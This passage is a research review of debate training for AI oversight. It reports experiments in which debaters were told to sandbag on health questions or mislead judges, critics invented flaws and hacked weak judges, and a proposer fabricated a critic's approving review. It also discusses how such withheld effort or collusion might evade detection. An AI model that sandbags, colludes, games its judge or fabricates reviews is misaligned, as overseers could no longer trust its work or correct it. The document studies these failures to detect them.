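The evidence so far does not settle whether competition or collusion is the stronger force. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that adding an opponent made a proposer less likely to fool its judge, so competition can work when neither side has been given a reason to collude. Brown and colleagues did instruct their debaters to hold back on certain questions. They at first suspected collusion, but ruled it out because the debaters agreed less on those questions than on the rest.

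Overseers could test for collusion by showing a critic the same flawed programs twice, labeled once as written by a copy of itself and once as written by an unrelated model. If the critic reports fewer flaws when told a copy wrote them, it may be protecting the copy. Equal rates would be less informative, because a critic that aims to leave flaws in place has reason not to report them whoever wrote the code.

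## What have experiments on debate training found?

Debate training has had mixed success with models that start out holding back. In one set of experiments, it overrode an instruction to mislead the judge. In another, debaters kept underperforming on one topic but recovered on all others.

### A critic that deferred on health questions

Brown, Kirch and colleagues began with a simplified one-round debate in which only the critic was trained. The proposer answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge exam for language models, and deliberately gave false answers to a random half of them. The critic, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, had to agree or disagree with each answer. It could not do well by always disagreeing, because half of the answers were true.

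The researchers told the critic to be uncritical about health, collected its replies, and fine-tuned it on those replies without the instruction, so that it would habitually defer to false health answers.

The model caught 56% of the lies about health before this fine-tuning and 8% afterwards. The earlier result is also concerning, because the model let 44% of the lies pass although nobody had asked it to hold back. The researchers checked only once whether it knew each answer, so it may have guessed some correctly, but lucky guesses probably don't explain all of the lies it missed.

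In reinforcement learning, the critic earned 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, with one exception. When it agreed with a false health answer, a judge of strength c withheld the reward with probability c and paid it otherwise. Deferring therefore earned 1 − c on average, while catching the lie always earned 1. The benefit of catching it was

1 − (1 − c) = c.

The researchers tried judge strengths of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 1. Even the weakest judge favoured honesty, but only by 0.1 points. They also used a variant of GRPO that discourages a bad verdict even when every attempt in a group makes the same mistake, which gave the critic a better chance of recovering.

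Even under the perfect judge, recovery was slow. In the last three tests of training, the critic caught 58%, 64% and 74% of the health lies, and it was still improving when the run ended after 6,380 steps. A control model without the deferential fine-tuning had levelled off near 90% long before that. These tests used only about 54 questions, so sampling error could move the 74% by about 12 points either way.

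The gap between the deferential critic and the control grew steadily as the judge weakened. The models' starting points explain part of this gap. The pressure on each model to change is measured by a covariance, which here equals q(1 − q)c, where q is the share of lies the model lets pass. The covariance was 0.074c for the deferential critic and 0.246c for the control, so the control began with over three times as much pressure to improve under any judge. Under the weakest judge, the deferential critic's covariance was only 0.007. This measure does not account for the modified algorithm, so it is only a rough guide.

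Weaker judges in this experiment were also noisier, and Brown and colleagues could not fully separate the effect of the smaller penalty from that of the noise. They think the smaller penalty mattered more. Consistent with this, the gap kept growing as c fell from 0.5, where the noise is greatest, to 0.1.

Training against two real AI judges went slightly worse than training against simulated judges of the same measured strength. This may be because a simulated judge errs at random, so it will eventually penalise the critic for deferring on any given question. A real judge may miss the same lie every time, in which case the critic is always rewarded for deferring on that question. The researchers didn't test this explanation, but in unfinished follow-up work they found that an evaluator with a fixed set of blind spots also delayed recovery.

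### Debaters told to fail on one topic

In their second experiment, Brown and colleagues trained both sides through self-play. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which the researchers had first fine-tuned to give wrong answers with convincing reasoning to every MMLU question. During reinforcement learning, they prompted the debaters to always choose "A" on health questions and to answer normally on everything else. In some prompts they ordered this directly, and in others they asked the model to play a covertly misaligned AI.

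The proposer defended an answer, and the critic attacked it and gave its own. In longer debates, both could read the exchange so far and change their answers. The judge was either an automatic check against the right answer or another Qwen3 model. Training ran for 256 steps of 128 debates each. Of these 32,768 debates, about 4,600 (14%) concerned health.

The other subjects served as a check on the training method, which would have been at fault if accuracy had failed to recover on any subject. The proposer's accuracy on other subjects climbed back towards the original model's level, while on health it generally improved much more slowly. Extra rounds of debate slowed recovery slightly on other subjects and more on health.

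The details did not fit successful sandbagging, although the result looked like it. The debaters followed the instruction badly, and judges tended to penalise them when they tried to follow it. The choice of judge made little difference, and the researchers had also ruled out collusion. Longer debates delay rewards, but this should have slowed learning on every subject, so it does not easily explain why health suffered more.

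### When improvement stops spreading

The researchers then varied the share of health questions in training, and repeated the runs without the instruction to sandbag.

| Health questions in training | With the instruction | Without the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| About 14% | Health recovered much more slowly than other subjects | Both recovered quickly |
| 50% | Both recovered at the same slow rate | Both recovered quickly |
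| None | Health barely improved | Health recovered almost as well as other subjects |

Performance on health questions did not lag when they made up half of the training, which suggests that the instruction had not made the debaters effective sandbaggers. Without the instruction, a debater that learned to answer history questions properly also improved on health questions. With the instruction, improvement on other subjects hardly carried over, so performance on health questions depended on the few included in training. Brown and colleagues call this generalisation splitting.

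They explain that training a debater to answer ordinary questions correctly usually also reinforces correct answers to health questions. But a debater instructed to sandbag on health questions reasons about that instruction before it answers them. Training on ordinary questions never includes this reasoning and does little to reinforce giving a correct answer after it. The debater could still benefit from the training if it sometimes skipped the reasoning, but it seldom does.

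Having debaters write something else before answering doesn't seem to be enough to produce the effect. It did not appear when the researchers had debaters write a haiku before each health answer. They suspect that the answer has to depend on the earlier reasoning in some way, but they can't say exactly how. The closest precedent they know of is the Sleeper Agents experiments, in which a model's response to a hidden trigger survived safety training that never included the trigger.

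Generalisation splitting means a debater can keep underperforming even when it is bad at sandbagging and its judge notices. An overall average can easily hide this. Suppose a debater reaches 80% accuracy on most subjects but stays at 30% on health. If health makes up 14% of the test, the debater's overall accuracy is 73%, which wouldn't look suspicious.

Brown and colleagues acknowledge that they used small models on exam questions, which are unlike the tasks that need debate. Each experiment tested only one kind of built-in fault, and neither included a realistic countermeasure. They could rebalance the training mix only because they knew which topic to add. They also say that generalisation splitting may not be the best explanation.

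They nevertheless conclude that exploration hacking may be a more serious problem in debate than in ordinary reinforcement learning, mainly because judges are weak and rewards arrive late. Their evidence on weak judges is mixed, since the judge's strength mattered in the first experiment but hardly at all in the second. They also point out that developers could avoid some late rewards by using a debate to reward each action an AI agent takes, instead of waiting for the task to finish.

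### Debate training on competition mathematics

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind mainly studied models without a planted fault, to test whether adding a critic stops a proposer from learning to fool its judge. The debaters were versions of a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. The judge alone could solve about two thirds of the problems. The debaters started slightly below that level but soon passed it.

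The researchers compared three ways of rewarding the proposer. Only the third based the reward on the correct answers. In the other two, the researchers used those answers only to measure progress.

| Source of the proposer's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge who reads only the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge who also reads a critique | 74.7% |
| Check against the correct answer | 77.3% |

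Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's opinion alone and training on the correct answers:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45.

The more important difference came after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, the proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts became less accurate. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak for the rest of training. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that holds its gains is much safer than one that requires stopping at the right moment.

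The proposer that trained alone learned to write comments in the voice of the judge or a critic. It did this in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all by 60%. In one wrong solution to a puzzle about a pile of letters, it made up a review by a critic called "Bob", who could find no flaws, although no Bob took part in that run.

The two-point difference in peak accuracy is less certain than the difference in what happened after the peak. The debate figure pools four runs with different word limits or prompts, and the figure without a critic pools three. The researchers give a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but caution that this is too high because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. Debate training also took longer to reach its peak.

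In preliminary runs, training against a fixed critic worked about as well as training with no critic, or worse. Allowing draws did not improve the results. Kenton and colleagues infer that the critic has to train alongside the proposer. This seems to conflict with Arcadia Alignment's sampling experiments, where choosing stronger critiques barely improved the proposer. But sampling cannot reproduce a long training run, in which the proposer learns new tricks and the critic has to adapt.

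### From concessions to constant objections

Kenton and colleagues' default prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions and to report only errors that changed the final answer. The critic conceded some solutions early in training but rarely did so later. Critics trained with another prompt, which asked for the strongest evidence against every solution, ended up behaving the same way. The critic received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution, and this reward affected its behavior more than the wording of the prompt did.

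Fewer concessions do not necessarily mean better criticism. Late in training, roughly three quarters of the proposer's answers were correct, so a critic that almost always objected was mostly objecting to correct answers. Some of its objections pointed to steps the proposer had skipped. Others quibbled over the wording of the problem, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex, and these seldom won a majority of the judge's votes.

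In one debate, the proposer was asked to minimise an expression and based its answer on a value that the variables could never reach. The critic explained this in under 100 words, and the judge correctly rejected the solution. In another, the proposer correctly solved a problem about logarithms. The critic claimed that the solution's treatment of a special case was contradictory, but the judge worked through the algebra and dismissed the objection.

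The researchers used cross-play to check whether the debaters were still improving, pairing each saved version of the proposer with critics saved slightly earlier and later in training. Later critics won more often against a fixed proposer for roughly the first 25% of training, and later proposers won more often against a fixed critic until about 40%. After that, neither side improved consistently.

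Cross-play can show that a critic has stopped getting better, but not that it is doing its best. If every version saved during training leaves out a certain kind of flaw, the win rates level off just as they would if the critic had reached the limit of its ability.

The critic was also prone to judge hacking. Kenton and colleagues report that the proposer's accuracy collapsed in preliminary runs without a word limit. In the main runs, they limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised any excess. The critic still used bold type and capital letters, and insisted that the judge had to reject the solution. With a 150-word limit, it was more aggressive and occasionally dominated the debates, although the proposer's accuracy held steady.

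The word limit makes it harder to judge effort. A critic may have found a subtle error while reasoning privately, where it had no limit, but lacked the space to explain it properly. Its critique would then be short and shallow because of the word limit. In an October 2026 review of this research, Carro and colleagues described preventing debaters from exploiting the judge as an open challenge.

### Debaters told to mislead the judge

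In a further test, Kenton and colleagues told the proposer to solve the problem correctly in its private reasoning, then plant one subtle mistake and give a convincing but wrong final answer. In some runs with a weakened judge, they also told the critic to steer the judge towards the wrong verdict by defending wrong solutions and inventing flaws in correct ones.

At first the proposer followed its instruction to give a wrong answer, but clumsily. It made unexplained leaps in logic and sometimes revealed the instruction with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". On one problem, its working led to no solution and it just stated a number at the end. The critic with the misleading prompt was vague, and it often overlooked obvious errors or agreed with clearly flawed mathematics, as a critic making little effort would.

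Training largely overcame the instruction to the proposer. The proposer's accuracy started much lower than that of a proposer with the normal prompt but peaked at a similar level, and by late in training the two proposers' behaviour looked the same. The researchers think solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a mistake.

The critic also changed, but it did not become honest. Late in training, it was making up arithmetic errors and bluffing, and the weakened judge believed it. This is probably because its reward conflicted with only half of its instructions. The critic earned 1 − r whether the solution was right or wrong, so it lost reward when it defended a wrong solution and gained reward when it persuaded the judge that a right one was flawed. Training therefore discouraged its passivity but not its dishonesty. Even so, the proposer became about as accurate as it did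 when neither side had a misleading prompt.

### Why did one instruction fade and the other persist?

Both groups told debaters to do badly, but accuracy recovered fully in one case and only slowly in the other. A likely reason is that Kenton and colleagues gave the misleading prompt on every problem, whereas Brown and colleagues gave debaters a reason to fail on only one topic. Neither group tested this explanation.

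When the instruction applies to every problem, every debate is a chance to correct the debater's failures, because there are no ordinary problems on which it can improve while still failing on the rest. When the instruction applies to 14% of questions and what the debater learns on the others does not carry over, only training on that 14% helps.

The strongest support comes from a comparison within Brown and colleagues' second experiment. Fine-tuning had first taught their debaters to answer questions on every subject wrongly. When the prompt did not single out health, debate training corrected this on health even if it included no health questions, but when the prompt did, recovery on health depended on the training mix. The model and the type of task were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the prompt.

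Other differences between the two studies may have contributed. Kenton and colleagues used a different model and updated all of its weights, while Brown and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights. The instructions also differed in difficulty. A debater told to plant a subtle mistake, as in Kenton and colleagues' study, has more chances to slip than one told to always choose "A", and training can reinforce those slips. Difficulty doesn't fully explain the different results, though, because Brown and colleagues' debaters were also not good at following their simpler instruction.

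Two further runs could test the idea. The first would apply Kenton and colleagues' method with the misleading prompt on geometry problems alone. If the inference is right, accuracy on geometry would lag behind. The second would train Brown and colleagues' debaters only on health questions, and they should then recover on those questions at least as fast as they did with the even mix.

The studies also seem to disagree about whether longer debates help. Brown and colleagues found that longer debates slowed recovery. Kenton and colleagues found that adding a rebuttal from the proposer helped when they weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. With the rebuttal, the proposer trained under this weaker judge became nearly as accurate as one trained under the normal judge without a rebuttal. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, a rebuttal had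 not helped.

Part of the disagreement may come from how the two groups trained their debaters. For each debate, Kenton and colleagues chose one turn at random, sampled several versions of it with the same preceding turns, and trained only on those versions. This makes it easier to tell which turn led to the reward, so adding turns should slow learning less.

### Did training make any debater passive?

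The critics in the Google DeepMind runs became less passive, and training can make a critic much more active than they were. Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with those of Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker AI as the judge. In that study, the proposers became more accurate, but the critics learned to exploit the judge with spurious critiques.

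These critics harshly condemned nearly every solution, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. In longer debates, the critic first said the solution looked right, then attacked it in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. An overseer who read only the opening critique might have mistaken it for a low-effort concession.

According to Kenton and colleagues, the model in that experiment could already solve most of the problems before training. That may help explain the critics' behaviour, because a critic that rarely faces a wrong solution can usually win only by inventing a flaw.

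Such a critic is of little use to a judge, however much effort it puts in. Suppose it attacks 99% of wrong solutions and 98% of right ones, equally harshly. If half of the solutions are wrong, an attacked solution has about a 50% chance of being wrong, almost the same as without the critic.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, found something closer to passivity when they trained models for a different form of debate, called prover–estimator debate. Theorists designed it to stop a dishonest debater from hiding a flaw in a very large argument. One model, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks the claim where it predicts the estimator is most mistaken and breaks that one down. This repeats until the remaining claim is simple enough to check.

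Guan and Hou used questions about long passages of text. Both models began as copies of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and stronger AI models checked the final claims. If a claim's truth is y (1 for true and 0 for false) and the estimator's probability is p, the estimator received

−(y − p)².

The prover's reward encouraged it to expose the estimator's mistakes and to reach correct final answers.

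Neither model learned much. The prover's writing hardly differed from the original model's, and its average reward stayed mostly negative. Its smaller claims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, with no clear upward trend. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did not clearly do better. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter version, the estimator gave a probability near 0.5 at every step, even though it could see the passage.

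An estimator that always answers 0.5 loses exactly 0.25 whether the claim is true or false. This is the best possible strategy if true and false claims are equally common and the estimator cannot tell them apart. A model that could assess the claims but made no effort to would give the same answers, so the probabilities alone can't distinguish low effort from inability.

According to the paper's abstract, the models settled into degenerate strategies, some of which exploited the estimator's weaknesses. The measurements don't show the prover learning any such strategy, since it barely changed. It also had few chances to learn one, because the researchers updated it only once every five rounds, or about 20 times in a 100-round run.

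Guan and Hou argue that the failure comes from a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and what models can learn from them, not just from a lack of scale. Their evidence does not establish this. They acknowledge that their models were small, their debates shallow and their rewards noisy. The largest model took four days to complete 120 rounds.

They also didn't test whether the prover could break claims down better than it did, so there is no evidence that it was withholding anything. They recommend that future work collect the breakdowns a prover produces from prompting alone, measure their quality and keep the coherent ones before reinforcement learning begins. Researchers could then tell whether a prover that writes poor breakdowns after training was able to write better ones beforehand.

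## Could overseers ever be assured that no strong argument went untried?

A debater's reward may stop rising because it has learned to argue as well as it can, or because it never tries the arguments that would earn more. Any claim that debate training has made a system safe depends on telling these two apart. In a safety case sketched for the UK AI Security Institute in May 2025, Buhl and colleagues call the necessary evidence an "exploration guarantee". It would show that the debaters are not giving up much reward by leaving strategies unexplored.

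### What the safety case needs

The sketch concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. Developers send questions to the agent running in an offline datacentre, let it work for a fixed period such as 12 hours, receive something like a research paper, and then reset the datacentre. They train the agent through debate both before and during its use.

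To argue that this is safe, developers must show that training reached an approximate equilibrium of the debate game, and that the agent makes few mistakes at any such equilibrium. They must also show that mistakes stay rare during use and that a few would do no serious harm. The argument for honesty applies only if training reached such an equilibrium.

Let π_A and π_B be the policies of Alice, the proposer, and Bob, the critic. A policy covers how a debater argues in every debate, and u_A and u_B are the average rewards that the two policies earn. The pair is in approximate equilibrium if, for all alternative policies π′_A and π′_B,

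u_A(π′_A, π_B) ≤ u_A(π_A, π_B) + ε and

u_B(π_A, π′_B) ≤ u_B(π_A, π_B) + ε.

In words, neither debater can raise its expected reward by more than ε by changing only its own policy.

Developers can see fairly easily when further training has stopped helping, but the condition is much stronger because it covers policies that training never produced. Models can miss these policies without deliberately avoiding them. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes agents that settled on poor behaviour in simple simulated worlds because they never tried the better alternative. Giving them more precise credit for individual steps did not help, since there were no good steps to credit.

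The tolerance ε may have to be tiny. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, analyse the form of debate that the safety case has in mind. They consider equilibria in which Alice commits to a policy and Bob then replies as well as he can. In a July 2026 revision, which corrects an error in their main theorem, they prove that Alice answers more than 1 − 5δ of questions correctly if

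ε < δ / ρ^(d+1).

Here d is the number of levels at which the debate breaks claims into smaller ones, and ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to errors in its parts. The proof also assumes that Alice can nearly always answer the smaller claims. If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies find this has ρ = 4. With ρ = 4, d = 3 and a target of 95% accuracy, ε must be below about 0.00004 when the reward for the final round is at most 1. If rewards have a standard deviation of 0.1 across debates, developers would need about 24 million debates to measure a single average that precisely.

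A larger ε allows serious omissions on rare subjects. Suppose one program in 1,000 leaks passwords, and Bob would raise his reward from 0.25 to 0.75 by saying so. If he never does, he loses only 0.0005 on average, so a developer who had shown that no change of policy gains more than 0.01 would not have ruled out that silence. Testing each sensitive subject separately would help, as long as the developer knows which subjects to test.

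Buhl and colleagues add a further check on finished papers. A copy of the model debates each paper several times, and developers use the paper only if it passes every time. If this checker has a random 50% chance of flagging a false claim in each debate, five debates will catch the claim 97% of the time. But if it consistently avoids flagging that kind of claim, more debates don't help, so the checker needs its own exploration guarantee.

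They say that nobody yet knows how to obtain such a guarantee, and they offer six early ideas, each in a sentence or so.

### Predicting the gains from exploration

Developers could train a separate model to predict how much more reward a debater could earn by exploring. For training examples, they could take debaters from partway through past training runs and record how much each one's reward later rose. If the prediction for the current debater were near zero on every subject, that would be reassuring, provided the predictor had done well on runs it had not seen.

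Past runs record only the gains that debaters actually made. If earlier critics also kept quiet about password leaks, the predictor has no examples showing that mentioning them would have produced a gain.

Models with known hidden abilities would make a good test of a predictor. The experiments in *Exploration Hacking* used prompts or fine-tuning to make models hold back during training. A useful predictor would forecast a large gain for such a model and little gain for one that was doing its best. Buhl and colleagues do not report testing any predictor.

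### Comparing the debater with a trusted model

Developers could instead use best-of-n sampling on a model they trust not to sandbag, usually a weaker one. The trusted model would argue the same side against the same opponent, and developers would measure how the reward for its best draft rises as it writes more drafts. This would give a rough minimum for what the main debater should have learned to do with more training.

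Suppose a trusted critic wins 30% of debates with one draft and 45% when a judge picks the best of 64 drafts. If the trained critic wins only 38%, it falls at least seven points short, and overseers can read the trusted critic's winning drafts to see what the trained critic left out. If the trained critic wins 55%, it passes, but it might have been capable of 70%.

The test therefore becomes weaker as the debater becomes more capable than the trusted model, which is when overseers most need it. An honest debater can also fail the test if the winning drafts succeeded by exploiting the judge. Arcadia Alignment's experiments applied best-of-n to whole debates, but one model wrote all the arguments in each experiment, so none compared a trusted model with an untrusted one.

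### Explaining why training stopped

Overseers could also look inside the debater for the reason its reward levelled off. Buhl and colleagues suggest using heuristic explanations, an idea developed at the Alignment Research Center. A heuristic explanation is a formal account of how a network's parts produce its behaviour. Unlike a proof, it may have to change when someone points out a consideration it omits.

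If a critic never mentions password leaks, an explanation of its behaviour would be worrying if it included a mechanism that recognises leaks and makes the critic less likely to write about them. It would be reassuring if it accounted for the omission without such a mechanism, perhaps because the critic cannot recognise leaks. But an explanation could account for nearly everything the critic does and still miss a small mechanism that suppresses mentions of leaks.

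Buhl and colleagues cite the general idea but no application of it to a debater. They strongly expect exploration guarantees to require new methods for examining models' internals.

### Finding training data with an outsized effect

A debater that is holding back might improve dramatically after a little of the right training. To look for this, developers could estimate

dR/dh at h = 0,

where R(h) is the reward the debater would reach if they replaced a fraction h of its training data with a new kind. If a small amount of data about password leaks would raise the reward sharply, the debater may have been avoiding the subject. If no kind of data has an unusually large effect, that is some reassurance.

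Retraining on every kind of data would be expensive. Singular learning theory, which studies how a model's performance changes as its weights move, may offer a shortcut. Researchers use it to estimate "susceptibilities", which measure how parts of a network respond to slight changes in the training data. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) applies the theory to reinforcement learning and suggests, but does not test, varying the reward or the starting situation instead. In a debate, the starting situation would be the question and the assigned side.

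A test that varies only the questions could miss the most disciplined sandbaggers. If Bob never mentions leaks, giving him slightly more programs with leaks will change nothing, because none of his speeches will earn the extra reward. But giving him examples of good critiques could have a large effect.

A large effect can also have a cause other than sandbagging, since a debater may improve quickly on any subject it has rarely practised. Brown and colleagues found that training on more health questions greatly sped up their debaters' recovery on health, even though those debaters were bad at sandbagging.

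### Learning from deliberately faulty models

Developers could also deliberately plant a fault in copies of their debater and check whether their training methods remove it. If skilled teams repeatedly tried to make the model resist training and failed, exploration hacking would seem less likely in the original. If 20 faulty copies were trained and all recovered, developers could say with 95% confidence that no more than about 14% of similar copies would resist. The result would not cover faults that nobody thought to plant.

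Researchers have tried this, and the results so far do not rule out exploration hacking. The models in *Exploration Hacking* could resist reinforcement learning, although supervised training overcame their resistance. The debaters that Brown and colleagues trained kept underperforming for a reason the researchers had not anticipated.

A fault that arises naturally may also behave differently from a planted one. *Exploration Hacking* suggests that a model could learn strategic reasoning from reinforcement learning and safety goals from other training, then combine them to resist further training. This could happen even if no single stage rewarded exploration hacking. The paper calls for research into whether it does happen, and for a benchmark of how readily leading models attempt exploration hacking.

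### Training one debater against a frozen opponent

In the remaining proposal, developers train Bob further while keeping Alice's policy fixed. Buhl and colleagues write that if Alice's reward does not fall significantly, this is evidence that Alice was not exploration hacking. But the result mainly concerns Bob. Let π′_B be Bob's policy after the extra training. Because the two rewards add up to one,

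u_A(π_A, π_B) − u_A(π_A, π′_B) = u_B(π_A, π′_B) − u_B(π_A, π_B).

Alice's loss equals Bob's gain. If both are close to zero, Bob found no better way to argue during the extra training. This does not show whether Alice could do better, because she was not allowed to change.

Suppose Alice's programs win 50% of debates, but she could write programs that would win 80%. If Bob is already doing his best, training him further will leave Alice's reward at 50%, which looks reassuring even though she is holding back.

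If Alice had been relying on Bob to overlook her mistakes, a better Bob would have exposed them and her reward would have dropped. A steady reward is therefore some evidence against collusion in which Bob protects Alice, but it is not evidence that Alice gave the best answers she could.

To check Alice's effort, developers also need to freeze Bob and train Alice. Suppose neither debater could gain more than ε from any change of policy. Write B* for Bob's best reply to whichever policy Alice uses. Then for any alternative policy π′_A,

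u_A(π′_A, B*) ≤ u_A(π′_A, π_B) ≤ u_A(π_A, π_B) + ε ≤ u_A(π_A, B*) + 2ε.

The first inequality holds because Bob's best reply is the worst one for Alice. The second follows from the limit on Alice's gain, and the third from the limit on Bob's. Alice is therefore within 2ε of the best she could do against an opponent who always replies optimally, as the theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues requires.

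If Alice gains against a frozen Bob, she may have been withholding better answers, or she may have found a trick that Bob would learn to refute if he could train too.

Even if extra training finds no policy that does better, one may still exist, because real training runs can miss it. If Bob avoided an argument throughout his original training, he may keep avoiding it during the extra training. Developers could make the test harder to evade by first training Bob on good critiques from people or a trusted model.

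The extra training must also last long enough. Brown and colleagues trained a critic against a frozen liar, and the critic was still improving when the run ended, even with a perfect judge. A test that stopped there would have underestimated the critic's ability.

False alarms are also possible. If Bob learned to win just by arguing at greater length, a frozen Alice could not adapt, and her reward could collapse even if Bob had never withheld a good argument.

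Only that experiment and the critic training by Kenton and colleagues come close to this proposal. But Brown and colleagues had planted the critic's fault themselves, and Kenton and colleagues relied on correct answers that overseers would not have. Neither experiment used the ordinary debate reward to test whether a debater of unknown effort was holding back.

### Forcing better arguments into training

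Developers can also make exploration hacking harder without measuring it first. In notes for Redwood Research published in March 2025, Ryan Greenblatt recommends aggressively training debaters to point out flaws that people have inserted or already know about, both in the original work and in the other debater's arguments. If people cannot write a whole strong speech, they can correct or separately rate individual steps in the model's own speech.

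He also suggests training several different models on the best arguments that any of them finds. Suppose three critics never mention password leaks, but a fourth does so in 5% of its speeches. If each writes eight speeches about a program with a leak, there is a 34% chance that at least one speech will mention the leak. All four can then learn from that speech. To prevent this, the critics would all have to avoid the same arguments.

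Testing a critic on known flaws cannot rule out sandbagging if the critic is more capable than any person. It could report every flaw that people might have planted and hide the ones it is confident they would never find. People might understand a hidden flaw once someone explained it, so the missing critique would have been useful to a judge.

Greenblatt hopes the critic would sometimes misjudge which flaws people know about. Training on one such mistake might make it slightly more likely to report other flaws, and rewards for reporting those could make it more likely still. To resist this, the critic would have to improve in some areas while still holding back in others.

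The evidence for a cascade is weak. In experiments with password-locked models, reinforcement learning recovered hidden abilities fairly efficiently, but not as quickly as a rapid cascade would predict. If training on a few mediocre examples broke a general habit of holding back, a model might temporarily do better than one trained on many such examples. The experiments showed at most a small and inconsistent effect of this kind. The models had no coherent aims of their own to protect, so a deliberately sandbagging model might respond differently.

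### Is this easier than detecting scheming?

Buhl and colleagues argue that exploration guarantees are a better target than direct tests for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers would reject. Scheming is hard to define precisely, whereas an exploration guarantee concerns performance on a known objective. If Bob kept quiet about a leak, an overseer would need to determine whether he could have earned substantially more by mentioning it, but not whether he kept quiet from habit or as part of a plan.

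This is an advantage, and it also covers low effort unrelated to scheming. But a clearly defined problem can still be very hard to solve. Buhl and colleagues call the lack of exploration guarantees a major gap in their safety case. Redwood Research, which analyzed sandbagging separately, expects that developers can easily train it away in some areas but sees little hope of preventing it in others.

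The more fundamental objection is that the guarantee concerns reward, which comes from the judge. Suppose Bob knows of a subtle but fatal flaw, but the judge cannot follow the explanation. Bob receives 0.25 whether or not he mentions the flaw, so the debate can meet the equilibrium condition exactly even though the strongest argument goes untried.

Debaters that explore more may also find better ways to mislead the judge, and a poor judge can reward them for it. Similarly, in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed the agents' move to an unsafe shortcut that earned high reward. Word limits can prevent some misleading arguments, but a guarantee obtained under a 100-word limit would not cover an argument that needs 300 words.

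Buhl and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and say that exploration guarantees are much more useful when developers trust the reward. They expect the judge's random errors to average out over training, so they worry about systematic ones. They propose trial debates in subjects such as mathematics, where developers can compare the judge's verdicts with the right answers. But they note that a judge who does well there may not do well on questions whose answers nobody can check.

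## Do transcripts, reasoning traces or model internals reveal withheld effort?

Even if overseers cannot guarantee that training explored every strong argument, they can look for signs that a particular debater is holding back. They can read its speeches, then read its private reasoning, and finally examine or disturb the network itself, which requires more work and more access to the model.

### What a transcript can show

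Every debate leaves a transcript, so overseers can start there with almost no extra work. Four signs of low effort are easy to count, but each can also have innocent causes.

| Sign | How to count it | Innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswered claims | Share of the opponent's claims that the reply never addresses | The claims are true or irrelevant, or the word limit is tight |
| Concessions | Share of debates in which the debater accepts the other side's case | The other side is right, or honesty training discourages arguing for falsehoods |
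| Generic rebuttals | Share of objections that name no line, step or quotation | The debater suspects an error but cannot locate it |
| Short speeches | Words used as a share of the limit | The prompt asks for brevity, or one objection is enough |

Overseers can test whether a rebuttal is generic by attaching it to a different answer and asking a reader whether it still makes sense. "The reasoning has gaps" would make sense as a reply to almost anything, unlike a specific objection such as "line 14 never closes the file", which applies to very few programs.

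Suppose a critic leaves 15% of its opponent's claims unanswered on most subjects but 60% on computer security. It may be hiding security flaws, or it may know little about security. Overseers can ask the same model about the unanswered claims outside a debate. If it correctly rejects them there, ignorance probably doesn't explain its silence. If it gets them wrong, the overseers learn little, because a sandbagging model may also answer direct questions badly.

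Like quality ratings, these counts miss arguments that the debater left out. A critic that makes long, specific complaints about slow code to avoid mentioning a password leak may show none of the four signs.

Overseers could combine several weak signs of sandbagging by estimating how much more often a sandbagging debater shows each one than an honest debater does. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) describes Dyer and colleagues' theoretical proposal to build such tests from a model's behaviour over time, but reports that nobody has tried it on real data. The paper itself measures which answer positions a model favours when told to underperform on multiple-choice tests, so its measure does not apply to a critic that writes free text.

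### Tagging debates and comparing them with rewards

Brown and colleagues told debaters to sandbag on health questions by always choosing "A". They then used transcripts to work out why these debaters recovered so slowly on those questions.

A separate language model, which was not given the sandbagging prompts, tagged a large number of debate transcripts for a range of features. The researchers then checked how the tags correlated with the judge's rewards. Withholding the prompts matters because a model given them may label ordinary mistakes as sandbagging.

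Debaters often gave away their reasons for choosing a wrong answer, and judges penalised them for it. Choosing "A" also correlated more strongly with a penalty than choosing other wrong answers did. The debaters followed the instruction less and less as training went on. Brown and colleagues explain in their companion analysis that these findings led them to look for the cause in how improvement spread between subjects.

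Tagging therefore helped explain a fault that the researchers had planted, but it has not yet been shown to find an unknown one. Because the method relies on correlations between tags and reward, it would miss sandbagging skilful enough to fool the judge, which would incur no penalty. Difficult questions can also cause both vague speeches and low rewards, so overseers should compare several speeches on the same question.

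To catch omissions, the tagger needs a list of what the debater could have said. Overseers could create this list by planting flaws or by collecting objections from other critics, and the tagger could then mark which ones each speech includes.

### Suspicious readers

Experiments outside debate show that transcript readers can easily go wrong. In Taylor and colleagues' blinded auditing game, an automated reader flagged Baobab, a harmless model, for sandbagging on science questions. Baobab scored 49.9%, well above the trusted reference model's 30%, but the reader treated a score so close to half as something that might be a deliberate attempt to avoid attention. It also treated nonsensical arithmetic in Baobab's working as a sign of intent.

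Another harmless model, Yew, was a copy of the trusted reference model with extra layers that did nothing except make it look larger. The auditors expected a larger model to do better, so they took Yew's ordinary mistakes, such as repeating commands that had already failed, as signs of sandbagging.

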